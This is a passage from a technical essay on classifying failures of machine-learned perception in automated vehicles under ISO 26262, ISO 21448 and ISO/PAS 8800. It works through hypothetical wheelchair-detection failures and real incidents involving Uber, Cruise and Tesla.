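| Exposure | C1 (simply controllable) | C2 (normally controllable) | C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable) |
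|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | QM |
| E2 (low) | QM | **QM** | ASIL A |
| E3 (medium) | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E4 (high) | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |

The result is QM, but the function would need ASIL A if drivers were in this situation somewhat more often. The analysis also records that the activation is "not safety relevant", because the driver is responsible for using the function only where it is safe. That explanation seems inconsistent with an S2 rating, which means that people could be severely injured.

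They then analyse the same scenario under ISO 21448, again with S2 and C2. The screening there does not involve exposure, which developers consider only later, when they estimate the risk. If an event can injure someone and is not controllable in general, developers have to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. The function therefore requires a risk assessment under ISO 21448, although it required nothing further under ISO 26262.

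The paper is inconsistent about this rule. Its text sometimes requires an assessment if either severity or controllability is above zero, while its worked example requires both to be. It also claims that ISO 26262 will find no corresponding hazard if either rating is at most 1, but this is true only if both are. Its own rating table assigns ASIL B to an event rated S3, E4 and C1.

Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without estimating it, that the risk in their example exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they require the car to use several kinds of sensing to check that it is inside its domain. From this they derive illustrative requirements for the perception software, such as no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. At 100 km/h, that is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an acceptance criterion is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at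 that rate 999 out of 1,000 false classifications would have to end harmlessly. The case shows that a QM rating does not exempt a component from SOTIF analysis, but it does not show how often such components cause accidents.

Their requirements also include checking sensor calibration every ten minutes, because they count calibration drift as a functional insufficiency. An engineer who considers drift a hardware fault might ask for the same check under ISO 26262.

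This example supports both sides of the dispute about frameworks. It supports ISO because a separate SOTIF analysis caught an event dismissed in the functional safety analysis, and Werling and colleagues because two teams could analyse the same activation and reach different conclusions about whether it matters. But it weakens the latter's view that the division works up to level 2, because they rely on the driver to handle whatever the limits on steering and braking do not prevent. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that drivers may not know the conditions for safe hands-off driving, and in their example a driver lets go of the wheel because the system has indicated that they can.

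## Why learned components are hard to classify

When engineers write a detector's rules by hand, an investigator can compare the code with the specification. A learned detector gets its behaviour from training on example images. When it misses someone in a wheelchair at night, the investigator will find no line of code about wheelchairs, and perhaps no mention of them in the requirements either. Engineers can then disagree about whether the specification had a gap or the detector performed badly.

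### No complete description of a pedestrian

Nobody can write rules that sort every possible camera image into those with and without a pedestrian. If engineers define a pedestrian as an upright figure with a head, two arms and two legs, the definition leaves out a person in a wheelchair and a toddler in a pushchair, but includes a mannequin outside a clothes shop. Each correction brings new exceptions. The definition would also have to work on pixels, because a camera supplies nothing else. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

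Abrecht and colleagues make a similar point about descriptions of road scenes. A description for planning can list lanes, traffic lights and road users, but one for a camera also needs the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of every object. The combinations are practically infinite, so developers cannot specify their training data in detail. They recommend that developers use the operational design domain to plan where and when to record, and let varied real roads supply the other details, which means that some of what the detector learns comes from details no engineer chose.

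*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024), a dissertation on pedestrian detection, treats writing the specification as a separate challenge from meeting it. Safety researchers also describe a semantic gap between society's often unstated expectations of a car and the technical requirements that engineers can write down. For example, engineers may leave out a requirement to stop for wheelchair users because everyone already expects a car to do so.

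Engineers can still write partial rules. For example, a pedestrian does not jump ten metres between two camera frames, and a pedestrian who sits down is still a road user to protect. A detector that breaks such a rule is plainly wrong, but these rules do not help it recognise a wheelchair user in a dark image.

### Data and labels that do the work of requirements

To train a neural network to detect pedestrians, people draw a box around each pedestrian in thousands of images, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, or weights, until its boxes mostly match theirs. Whoever chooses the images and writes the labelling rules therefore helps decide what "pedestrian" means. If staff label a wheelchair and its user as "other object" under those rules, the network will learn to do the same.

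Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the steps for a detector of traffic signs on British roads. He wrote the example for the standards body BSI to show developers how to apply ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's AI guidance. He begins with the detector's safety requirements. It must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. Another requirement limits false detections.

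Developers cannot train a network directly on these sentences, so Hawkins translates them into a required score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines the share of signs the network finds, the share of its reports that are right, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The network must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins then derives requirements for the data, which he says "represent an encoding" of the requirements for the network. One requires each labelled box to enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Others require an equal number of samples of each British sign and images of every viable combination of conditions.

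Each translation of the requirements can lose information. In a combined score, strength in one respect can mask weakness in another, so Hawkins expects developers to justify the claim that a score of 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements. Position in metres also becomes an overlap between two boxes in an image, and developers have to calculate distances from the video to relate that overlap to metres.

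The data can also fail to meet the data requirements. Hawkins's example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain, but the data still lacks British signs that do not appear on German roads. They find too few images of heavy rain, so they create synthetic ones. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so they merge these into a single class. This balances the data but also changes the recognition task, because the detector can no longer tell these warnings apart.

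Even good data does not determine a single network, which machine-learning researchers call underspecification. Hawkins describes training many different candidates, keeping those that meet the requirements, and choosing the one with the best trade-off between missing signs and detecting signs that aren't there. Two networks can score equally well on the test images and behave differently on an unusual one, so the data set is at best an incomplete description of the behaviour the developers want.

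### One missed wheelchair user, five histories

An automated car is driving through a town at night, and someone in a wheelchair crosses ahead of it. The detector reports nothing and the car does not brake. Every piece of hardware works. The development records could show any of these histories:

1. The requirements never mentioned wheelchair users.
2. The requirements mentioned them, but the data specification did not.
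3. The data specification mentioned them, but a collection error left them out of the data.
4. The data contained them, but the trained network still missed them.
5. The trained network detected them, but its conversion for the vehicle's computer was faulty.

Suppose an automated car does not brake for a wheelchair user. If the requirements told it to brake for pedestrians and defined a pedestrian as a person on foot, the car behaved as specified, and the problem is an insufficiency of specification. If the requirements instead covered "all road users", they included wheelchair users even if the people who wrote them never thought of wheelchairs, and an engineer could call the same behavior a performance insufficiency.

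A requirement can also become incomplete over time. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many data sets lack. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The car might still brake for them, but its software could predict that they will move at walking pace.

**Missing from the data specification.** The detector had to find wheelchair users, but the engineer who listed the images to collect asked only for adults, children and people with umbrellas. The 35-metre detection range had a similar problem, because engineers derived too weak a requirement from a good one. If the data specification counts as part of the specification, the detector has an insufficiency of specification. If the data counts as development material instead, the detector fails to meet a clear requirement, which suggests a performance insufficiency.

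Suppose a data specification asks for 2,000 night-time images of wheelchair users and a crew records them, but an import script then deletes every image with a label it does not recognise. This looks like a systematic fault, because the script has an ordinary bug, and fixing it and retraining the network may solve the problem. But the script never runs in the car. The car contains a network that cannot recognise wheelchair users, which looks like a performance insufficiency.

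The first three histories can produce the same network. If the same images are missing and the rest of the training is identical, the weights will be identical, and the car will miss the same person. An investigator who has the car but not the development records cannot tell which of the three occurred.

When a network misses a rare case that was present in its training data, most engineers would call this a performance insufficiency. The camera image may be too dark, or the network too small to learn the case. The classification is less clear if the developers told the training program to count every error equally, because learning a rare case then did little to reduce the total error. Someone could regard that instruction as a defective specification.

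Developers usually train a network with precise numbers on large computers, then convert it to coarser numbers that a vehicle's computer can process quickly. This conversion can lose information. For example, if the converted network stores an internal signal in steps of 0.1, a signal of 0.04 from a faint outline is rounded to zero and the outline disappears. If a bug in the converter chose the wrong step size, this is a systematic fault. If the converter rounded exactly as its manual describes, the loss is closer to a performance insufficiency caused by limited computing power. Investigators can at least find this cause easily by running the same image through both versions of the network.

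### Four ways to choose a label

Three of the possible readings assign a single label. They lead to different results:

| History | Highest missing requirement | Missed target | Data set as specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not in the requirements | Specification | Specification | Specification |
| 2. Not in the data specification | Specification | Performance | Specification |
| 3. Lost in collection | Performance or fault | Performance | Specification |
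| 4. In the data, still missed | Performance | Performance | Performance |
| 5. Faulty conversion | Fault or performance | Performance | Fault or performance |

The first approach is to look for the highest level at which a requirement was missing. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives a fitting example, in which a training set lacks a type of animal because of an insufficient specification, and the network later fails to detect that animal on the road. The company calls this a specification insufficiency. This approach shows engineers which document to correct. If they only add images of the animal, the next project may start from the same defective document.

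With hindsight, however, engineers can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented a failure. For the fourth history, that requirement might be "detect wheelchair users in dark clothes on unlit wet roads". Unless engineers first agree how detailed a requirement has to be, this approach can turn every miss into an insufficiency of specification. They can't avoid the problem by specifying everything, for the reasons Abrecht and colleagues give.

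A second approach is to call the failure a performance insufficiency whenever the detector missed its target. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) comes close to this, stating that incomplete data sets and biased training data can lead to performance insufficiencies. UL Solutions labels much the same cause a specification insufficiency. Neither source gives a reason for its choice, and UL Solutions gives only one example, so they show that usage varies but not that there are two schools of thought.

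This approach lets engineers measure whether a detector met its target, but the result depends on how they worded the target. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 people, 50 of them wheelchair users at night, and the detector misses all 50 and 500 of the others. It still finds 99.45% of the people, so under this approach it meets a 99% target and has no performance insufficiency. If the developers had set a separate target for wheelchair users at night, the same detector would have failed it completely. The approach also gives an odd answer for the fifth history, because a plain software bug in the converter would count as a performance insufficiency.

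The third approach treats the data set as the specification. This fits the way a network acquires its behaviour, and Hawkins's description of data requirements as an encoding gives it some support, though he means the written requirements for the data, not the images. If the images were the specification, a network that reproduced a labelling error would be correct. Nobody could say that the third history involved a mistake either, because only the written data specification shows that images are missing. It makes more sense to count the data requirements and labelling rules as specification, and the images as an attempt to implement them. The third history then no longer counts as an insufficiency of specification, but the second still does.

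Some writers do not assign gaps in training to either of ISO's two kinds of insufficiency. Model Engineering Solutions, a software company, lists poor coverage in the training data as a separate source of risk, alongside limits of perception and incomplete specifications. Abrecht and colleagues, in their example of the unfamiliar sign, call the network's lack of training on similar signs the source of a functional insufficiency, but do not say whether it is a specification or a performance insufficiency.

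The remaining approach is to allow both labels at once, which ISO's definitions permit. In the second history, the data specification is incomplete and the detector doesn't meet its requirement. ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency doesn't mention a requirement, so even the network in the first history arguably has one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's view that component insufficiencies fall under both standards is similar. Gauerhof likewise argues that a comprehensive safety argument needs both specification and realisation.

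With two labels, engineers have a reminder to correct the data specification and to check that the retrained network can detect wheelchair users. But if nearly every failure gets both labels, they are no longer useful for comparing failures. Engineers can avoid this by recording the order of events, for example that an incomplete data specification led to a network with a performance insufficiency. For the third history, they would record that a fault in the import script led to the same insufficiency. This preserves information that a single label loses, but it takes more work and requires good development records.

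Such records are harder to keep for a network than for conventional software. Gauerhof points out that a network lacks the usual link between a requirement and the lines of code that implement it, and proposes explicit links between the documents, data and test results instead. With these links, an investigator could trace "wheelchair user" from the detector's requirement to the data specification and the images, and find where it was left out.

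### How ISO/PAS 8800 treats AI errors

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, including trained models.

ISO keeps the division between the two older standards for AI systems. Developers adapt ISO 26262 to address malfunctioning behaviour and extend ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. ISO's final draft listed the parts of ISO 26262 to adapt, which cover system development, software development and supporting processes, but the published introduction refers to the whole series.

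According to Hawkins, developers must meet the requirements of ISO 26262 to deal with random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". The word "classic" suggests that ISO treats errors from data and training as different. Hawkins makes the same distinction in his own example, which includes AI errors caused by functional insufficiencies but excludes those caused by hardware failures or by systematic faults in the execution platform (the computer and software that run the network). A faulty converter is a borderline case because it changes the network before the platform runs it.

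ISO proposes a causal model for functional insufficiencies, with classes of root causes. It also proposes a separate classification of errors by their effect on safety. Developers use the causal model to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk, so they need to know more about a failure than whether it was one of specification or performance.

The guidance has its own term for bad data, "dataset insufficiencies". Hawkins lists what developers have to do about them:

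- They must analyse the data for possible insufficiencies, find the root causes and work out whether these could violate a safety requirement.
- They must write data requirements that prevent the insufficiencies or reduce their effects.
- They must be able to trace the connection between the data requirements and the safety requirements for the AI system.

The second and third histories both involve a dataset insufficiency, but the developers would find it in different ways. In the second, the detector has a requirement about wheelchair users but there is no matching data requirement, which a reviewer can notice before anyone collects images. In the third, the matching data requirement exists, so someone has to inspect the data. Under the data requirements that Hawkins lists, developers don't have to label either case as a specification or performance insufficiency.

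Developers also have to compare the environment in which they built the network with the one in which it will run, and evaluate whether the differences affect safety. This requirement covers the fifth history both if the converter has a bug and if it only rounds too coarsely. ISO's draft lists the optimisation of a network's parameters under the same heading.

If a network still falls short of its requirements, even if only for some inputs, its developers must report this to those responsible for the larger system. For example, they might report that it finds wheelchair users only in daylight, and the vehicle's developers could then exclude night driving. Abbaspour and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving new safety requirements from insufficiencies that appear in operation. A miss that counts as a performance insufficiency today can therefore lead to a more detailed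 specification. Another team that then leaves out that detail will have an insufficiency of specification.

ISO acknowledges that it cannot set detailed requirements for every use of AI, because applications vary and the technology changes quickly. Its guidance focuses on helping each project build its own argument that the AI system is safe. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance and still classify the same missed detection differently.

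The guidance also covers systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a similar case, an AI system that estimates a battery's remaining charge. It considers ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient because the system has no complex sensors. If the training data included no measurements from very cold batteries, the gap would resemble the missing wheelchair users, but developers would address it without applying ISO 21448.

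Werling and colleagues agree with the guidance's emphasis on data and tools, but they find their own statistical methods largely suitable for both learned and conventional components. They ask for extra care with overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general pattern. They care most about how often the detector misses someone, whatever the cause.

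This makes the label less important, provided that the test data includes the people the detector misses. In the second history, the test data may not include them. A team that builds its test set from the same data specification will leave out wheelchair users again, and the measured miss rate will look acceptable. In Hawkins, people outside the development team create the final test set and add difficult combinations that experts suggest, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. An independent team would probably expose the third history, since its own images would include wheelchair users. It would expose the second only if it also looked beyond the data specification.

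### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the next editions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report on AI in safety functions across all industries. It classifies AI by its task and by how far existing safety standards can be applied to the technology. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technology, which the report places in Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 borrows from the report's general framework but does not explicitly use its classes.

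The report also covers fault models and a failure analysis of offline training, in which analysts examine how each step of the training process could go wrong. The import script in the third history would count as a failed step in such an analysis, which supports treating that history as a fault in development. According to slides by Simkin (2021), the committee planned to continue the report as a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

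ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* records that a project for a new technical report began on 2 June 2026, so developers may get more worked examples like Hawkins's. ISO plans a series of full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. The first part, on definitions and concepts, is a newly registered project. ISO could use it to state whether data requirements and labelling rules count as specification, which would settle how to classify the second history.

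## Classifying documented failures

Accident investigators look for probable causes, and companies that recall a vehicle have to describe a defect. Neither has to distinguish an insufficiency of specification from a performance insufficiency, so analysts assign those labels afterwards from whatever facts are public. The labels below are suggestions based on ISO's definitions, except where an analyst has published a label.

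### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had built the car from a production Volvo. An operator sat behind the wheel but was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline from the car's data. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip. ISO 21448 did not yet exist and covers series-production vehicles, so its terms apply to this prototype only by analogy.

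The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds it classified her as a bicycle, at 1.5 seconds as unknown, and at 1.2 seconds as a bicycle again, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe looks like a performance insufficiency, because the sensors detected the woman walking her bicycle for more than five seconds and the software still could not identify her. But the system only had classes for vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". Someone walking beside a bicycle resembles both a pedestrian and a bicyclist, and Uber may not have decided which class applied, which would be a gap in the specification. Uber's labelling rules and training data would show which explanation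 is right.

The changing classification was so harmful because the system was designed to stop using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's class changed. It then treated the object as static or, for some classes, assumed that it would follow its lane. The system therefore did not recognize that the woman was walking across the road. The software worked as designed, so this design rule is an insufficiency of specification in an element. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, which did not require better sensors.

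The treatment of pedestrians outside crosswalks seems best classified as an insufficiency of specification, though this is debatable. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", yet Uber tested by day and night on urban roads, where people do cross between crosswalks. The gap resembles the one in Salem and colleagues' crosswalk example. However, the NTSB also explains that the system could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. An engineer at Uber could therefore argue that the design covered jaywalkers and the classifier performed poorly. Even so, a design that protects jaywalkers only while their classification stays stable is a weak one. The requirements for path prediction and the list of test scenarios would show whether anyone had considered jaywalkers.

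The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to build up its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and planned another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

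Uber intended all of this, so the delay is an insufficiency of specification for the whole vehicle. Uber chose the delay because its perception software raised too many false alarms, so one could call a performance insufficiency the underlying cause, but that does not make the delay safe. Uber could have alerted the operator at once, and it had deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. The design relied on an attentive operator, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber's false-alarm records and its reasons for choosing one second would show whether anyone had weighed the risk.

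The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict the woman's path. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Even if it had immediately started braking within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. When the system first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42.

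### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It did find a wrong measurement and a wrong map:

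- Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg. The collision detection software wrongly concluded that she was at the side of the car. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.
- The car was already in the outermost lane. However, the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept the position as a place to stop.

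The design also allowed the car to move again by itself after hitting a person. A correct measurement, a correct map or a stricter rule about moving would each probably have prevented the dragging, so classifying the failure by what would have prevented it gives more than one label.

Cruise's account favours a performance insufficiency. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the system "inaccurately characterized" the collision and therefore pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. On this account, the system applied sound rules to a wrong measurement. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car stationary, but did not say whether the update improved the measurement or changed the rule, so the remedy doesn't show which was at fault.

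The case for an insufficiency of specification comes from Koopman, who argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that after such a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone underneath it. Waiting briefly would have helped, because remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. A side impact can also leave someone under a wheel, so a rule to pull over after one would be risky even if the software always located the impact correctly.

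The wrong map label resembles a systematic fault if the map counts as an element and somebody introduced the error while making it. Koopman replies that map errors are inevitable and the system has to tolerate them. If he is right, a design that could not tolerate one also had an insufficiency.

Because Exponent found no failed hardware or software, Koopman concludes that developers need to account for "functional insufficiencies", ISO's umbrella term, but he does not say whether these were insufficiencies of specification or performance. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) attributes several of the errors to limitations in the "computer driver's programming", which could also be either kind.

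The most defensible classification of the Cruise failure is a performance insufficiency in collision detection together with an insufficiency of specification in the rule that let the car move. To confirm this, an analyst would need the hazard analysis for pulling over and the requirements for collision detection, which may or may not have covered a person lying in front of the car. Cruise estimated that the problem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road tests were therefore unlikely to reveal the problem with the rule, but a reviewer could have questioned the rule by reading it.

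About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the car's system had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. This could be a limit of the prediction software, or perhaps nobody had required it to look for collisions between other road users. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. If they had felt the same way during development, they would probably not have written a requirement for such a scene.

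### The robotaxi that hit a bus

A Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The system wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the robotaxi braked too late.

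All three labels are plausible here. The system was predicting the movement of something it could not see, which suggests a performance insufficiency. But the rear section was clearly visible, so the sensors could collect the necessary data. If the designers based the prediction on the front section without considering what should happen when it was hidden, the specification was insufficient.

The software's history also makes a systematic fault a serious possibility. Cruise traced the problem to a release of 12 January 2023 and installed a correction across the fleet two days after the crash. Companies often handle ordinary bugs this way, but a release can introduce a bad design decision as easily as a coding error, and a company can reverse either quickly.

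An analyst would have to compare the January code with the design document for that change. If the document gave priority to the visible section, the code had a bug. If the code followed the document, the document was at fault. If the change was a retrained network, this comparison would be less useful, and the analyst would also need the training data and the requirements for articulated vehicles. Cruise may already have been using such a network in March, since Exponent describes the prediction software in the October car as a deep-learning model. Without any of these records, it is better to leave the crash unclassified. Koopman and Widen write in their list of incidents that the robotaxi tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, but they do not give the crash an ISO label either.

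### Tesla's rolling stops

The recall of software that rolled through stop signs, which Koopman and Widen also list, is much easier to classify because the manufacturer described the behaviour as intended. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars and gives seven conditions for the function:

1. The driver has enabled it in the settings.
2. The car is approaching an intersection where every road has a stop sign.
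3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The system detects no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. Visibility is sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car did not have to stop. This rule is an insufficiency of specification at the vehicle level, and Tesla remedied it by disabling the function rather than repairing any part of it. Tesla still called it a "defect" in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, using a US legal term that evidently covers intended behaviour.

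A defender of the design could call the rolling-stop specification only a potential insufficiency, because ISO's definition requires the specification to contribute to hazardous behaviour. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, and rolling slowly through an empty intersection is illegal but endangers nobody.

The other objection is that the fourth and fifth conditions depend on detection. If the system misses a cyclist and the car rolls through, a performance insufficiency has contributed. But the specification also treated "no cyclist detected" as if it meant "no cyclist present", and gave up the extra time that a full stop would have allowed the system and the driver. The original label of specification insufficiency therefore stands, with performance insufficiency as a second label. Tesla has published the rule, so the missing evidence is how often its system failed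 to detect people at such intersections.

### A recall for unexpected braking

In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024). The cars could brake unexpectedly while another road user was following closely, and that road user might then hit them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* gives two technical explanations: "diminished sensor precision" when the road user behind is very close, and a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead that is unrelated to the road user behind.

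Reduced precision at close range is a limit of technical capability, so Cruise's wording comes close to ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency. However, an imprecise measurement makes a car brake only if the software responds to it by braking. If engineers had specified hard braking whenever the distance behind was uncertain, that rule would be questionable too. The mistaken response to a risk ahead could come from a false detection, an overcautious rule or a bug. Logs of what the car detected just before it braked would let investigators rule out some of these.

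Uber had suppressed braking in Tempe to avoid false alarms. A poor trade-off between false alarms and missed detections can look like a weak sensor in one crash and a bad rule in another.

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Tesla used it to describe how the rolling stop worked. In the three Cruise filings, on the bus crash, the unexpected braking and the dragging (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023), the entry is "NR", for "not reported". Each of these forms gives some technical explanation elsewhere, but an analyst who collected only the cause fields would learn nothing from the Cruise recalls.

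### Classifying 2,500 disengagements by what went wrong

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, tried to classify failures on a much larger scale, using over 2,500 disengagements that companies testing automated vehicles reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. They could analyse more than 90% of the data, and found that functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as system faults.

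They classified output insufficiencies rather than dividing the insufficiencies into specification and performance. An observer can often see that a car has failed to detect a pedestrian without knowing why. They argue that the causes are too varied to classify comprehensively, and that finding them requires detailed knowledge of hardware and software that outsiders don't have.

To develop the classification, they also watched 32 videos of road tests, a little over ten hours in all, with vehicles from nine brands. Many of the videos showed the car's display, so they could compare what the system had detected with the street outside. They found 71 scenes with output insufficiencies and judged 62 of them (87%) to be critical for safety, meaning that a collision or other hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not taken over or other road users had behaved differently. They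 arrived at 16 types in four categories. The examples in the last column are additions from the cases above and from Abbaspour and colleagues' motorway scenario:

| Category | Types of output insufficiency | Standard of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Wrong position of the car itself; wrong map; missed object; ghost object; wrong position or size of an object; wrong class; wrong drivable space; wrong predicted path | The true situation | The bus that was supposedly still moving |
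| Traffic rule | Misread sign, light, lane marking or traffic controller; breach of a traffic rule | Traffic rules | Rolling through a stop sign |
| Motion plan | Counter-intuitive plan; indeterminate plan; unsafe path | Human intuition | Pulling over with a person under the car |
| Operational design domain | Wrong classification of the weather, road or traffic | The true situation | An ordinary road mistaken for a motorway |

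Errors in the world model and the motion plan were the most common, in both the reports and the videos.

The bus crash is easy to place in this table, although its cause remains open. Analysts can therefore count outputs consistently even when they can't agree on causes. But one type of output can have unrelated causes. In the simulations that Fu and colleagues ran with three driving systems, missed objects made up 23 of the 42 output insufficiencies. They noticed that an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame and make a system miss an object. Their classification wouldn't distinguish that kind of miss from a detector's failure to recognise an object, although engineers would fix the two problems differently.

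The five-to-one ratio is less certain than the classification of outputs because it depends on causes. Fu and colleagues counted a disengagement as a fault only if the company clearly reported one. A company that wrote "incorrect prediction" may have had a bug in its prediction code. Suppose the reports attribute 500 disengagements to insufficiencies and 100 to faults, but 100 of those 500 were really caused by bugs that the companies didn't mention. The true ratio would then be 400 to 200, or two to one. The videos don't resolve this uncertainty, because Fu and colleagues ruled out faults there partly on the basis that the car displayed no warning, and a unit-conversion bug would not trigger one.

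Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' reports are often ambiguous and differ in detail. Some of the videos came from the developers, who may have chosen flattering ones. The paper also promotes a system architecture for handling insufficiencies, which gave Fu and colleagues a reason to find many of them. *The Safety Shell* also names insufficiencies as the dominant cause of disengagements, but it offers little independent support because the two projects share authors. Disengagements are also a poor guide to crashes, because a cautious test driver may take over long before anything dangerous happens. It is fairly certain that companies in California reported far more insufficiencies than faults in 2021, but the exact ratio is less certain.

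### Whether two analysts would choose the same label

Fu and colleagues do not report whether two people classified the same disengagements independently, or how often they agreed. Two people might disagree, since UL Solutions labels much the same gap in training data differently than Patel and colleagues do.

A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading when one label is so common. Suppose two analysts each label five-sixths of the reports as insufficiencies and the rest as faults, but choose the reports at random. They will still agree on (5/6)² + (1/6)², or 72%, of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

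κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two analysts who agreed on 80% of the reports would score only (0.80 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Such a study would be more informative if analysts classified each case twice, first from the public filing and then from the development records. For the bus crash, they might start with three different labels and agree on one after reading the January design document. If they still disagreed after reading every record, the problem would lie in ISO's definitions.

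## What the classification changes in practice

When two analysts label the same crash differently, the difference matters only if it changes what someone does. For example, engineers might replace a camera instead of rewriting a rule, or a carmaker might send the problem back to its supplier.

### Choosing a remedy

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 covers changes that reduce risk. ISO groups them into system modifications, functional restrictions, handing over authority, and measures against foreseeable misuse.

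A system modification, such as a better camera or a new rule in the driving software, has to match the cause of the hazard. If the camera cannot pick out a dark coat, a better one helps, but a rule requiring the old camera to detect dark coats does not. A better camera also does not help if the car's rules do not cover pedestrians between parked vans, a gap that a new rule would fill. Engineers who misjudge the cause can spend months on a change that leaves the hazard in place.

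The label does not determine which documents have to change. ISO calls each change in Clause 8 a functional modification, which it defines as an "alteration of a functional specification". Even fitting a better camera changes the specification, for instance by making a sensor requirement stricter.

Functional restrictions, such as a narrower operational design domain (ODD), can address both performance and specification insufficiencies. Developers can forbid driving at dusk because the camera is too weak, or in towns because nobody has specified enough of what happens there. Limiting a car to motorways also removes many situations that nobody has thought of, so it offers some protection against unknown gaps in the specification. But the limit has to be enforced. Koopman and Widen argue that a car without a driver must refuse to start a trip outside its domain and respond safely if an unforeseen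 event forces it out at short notice.

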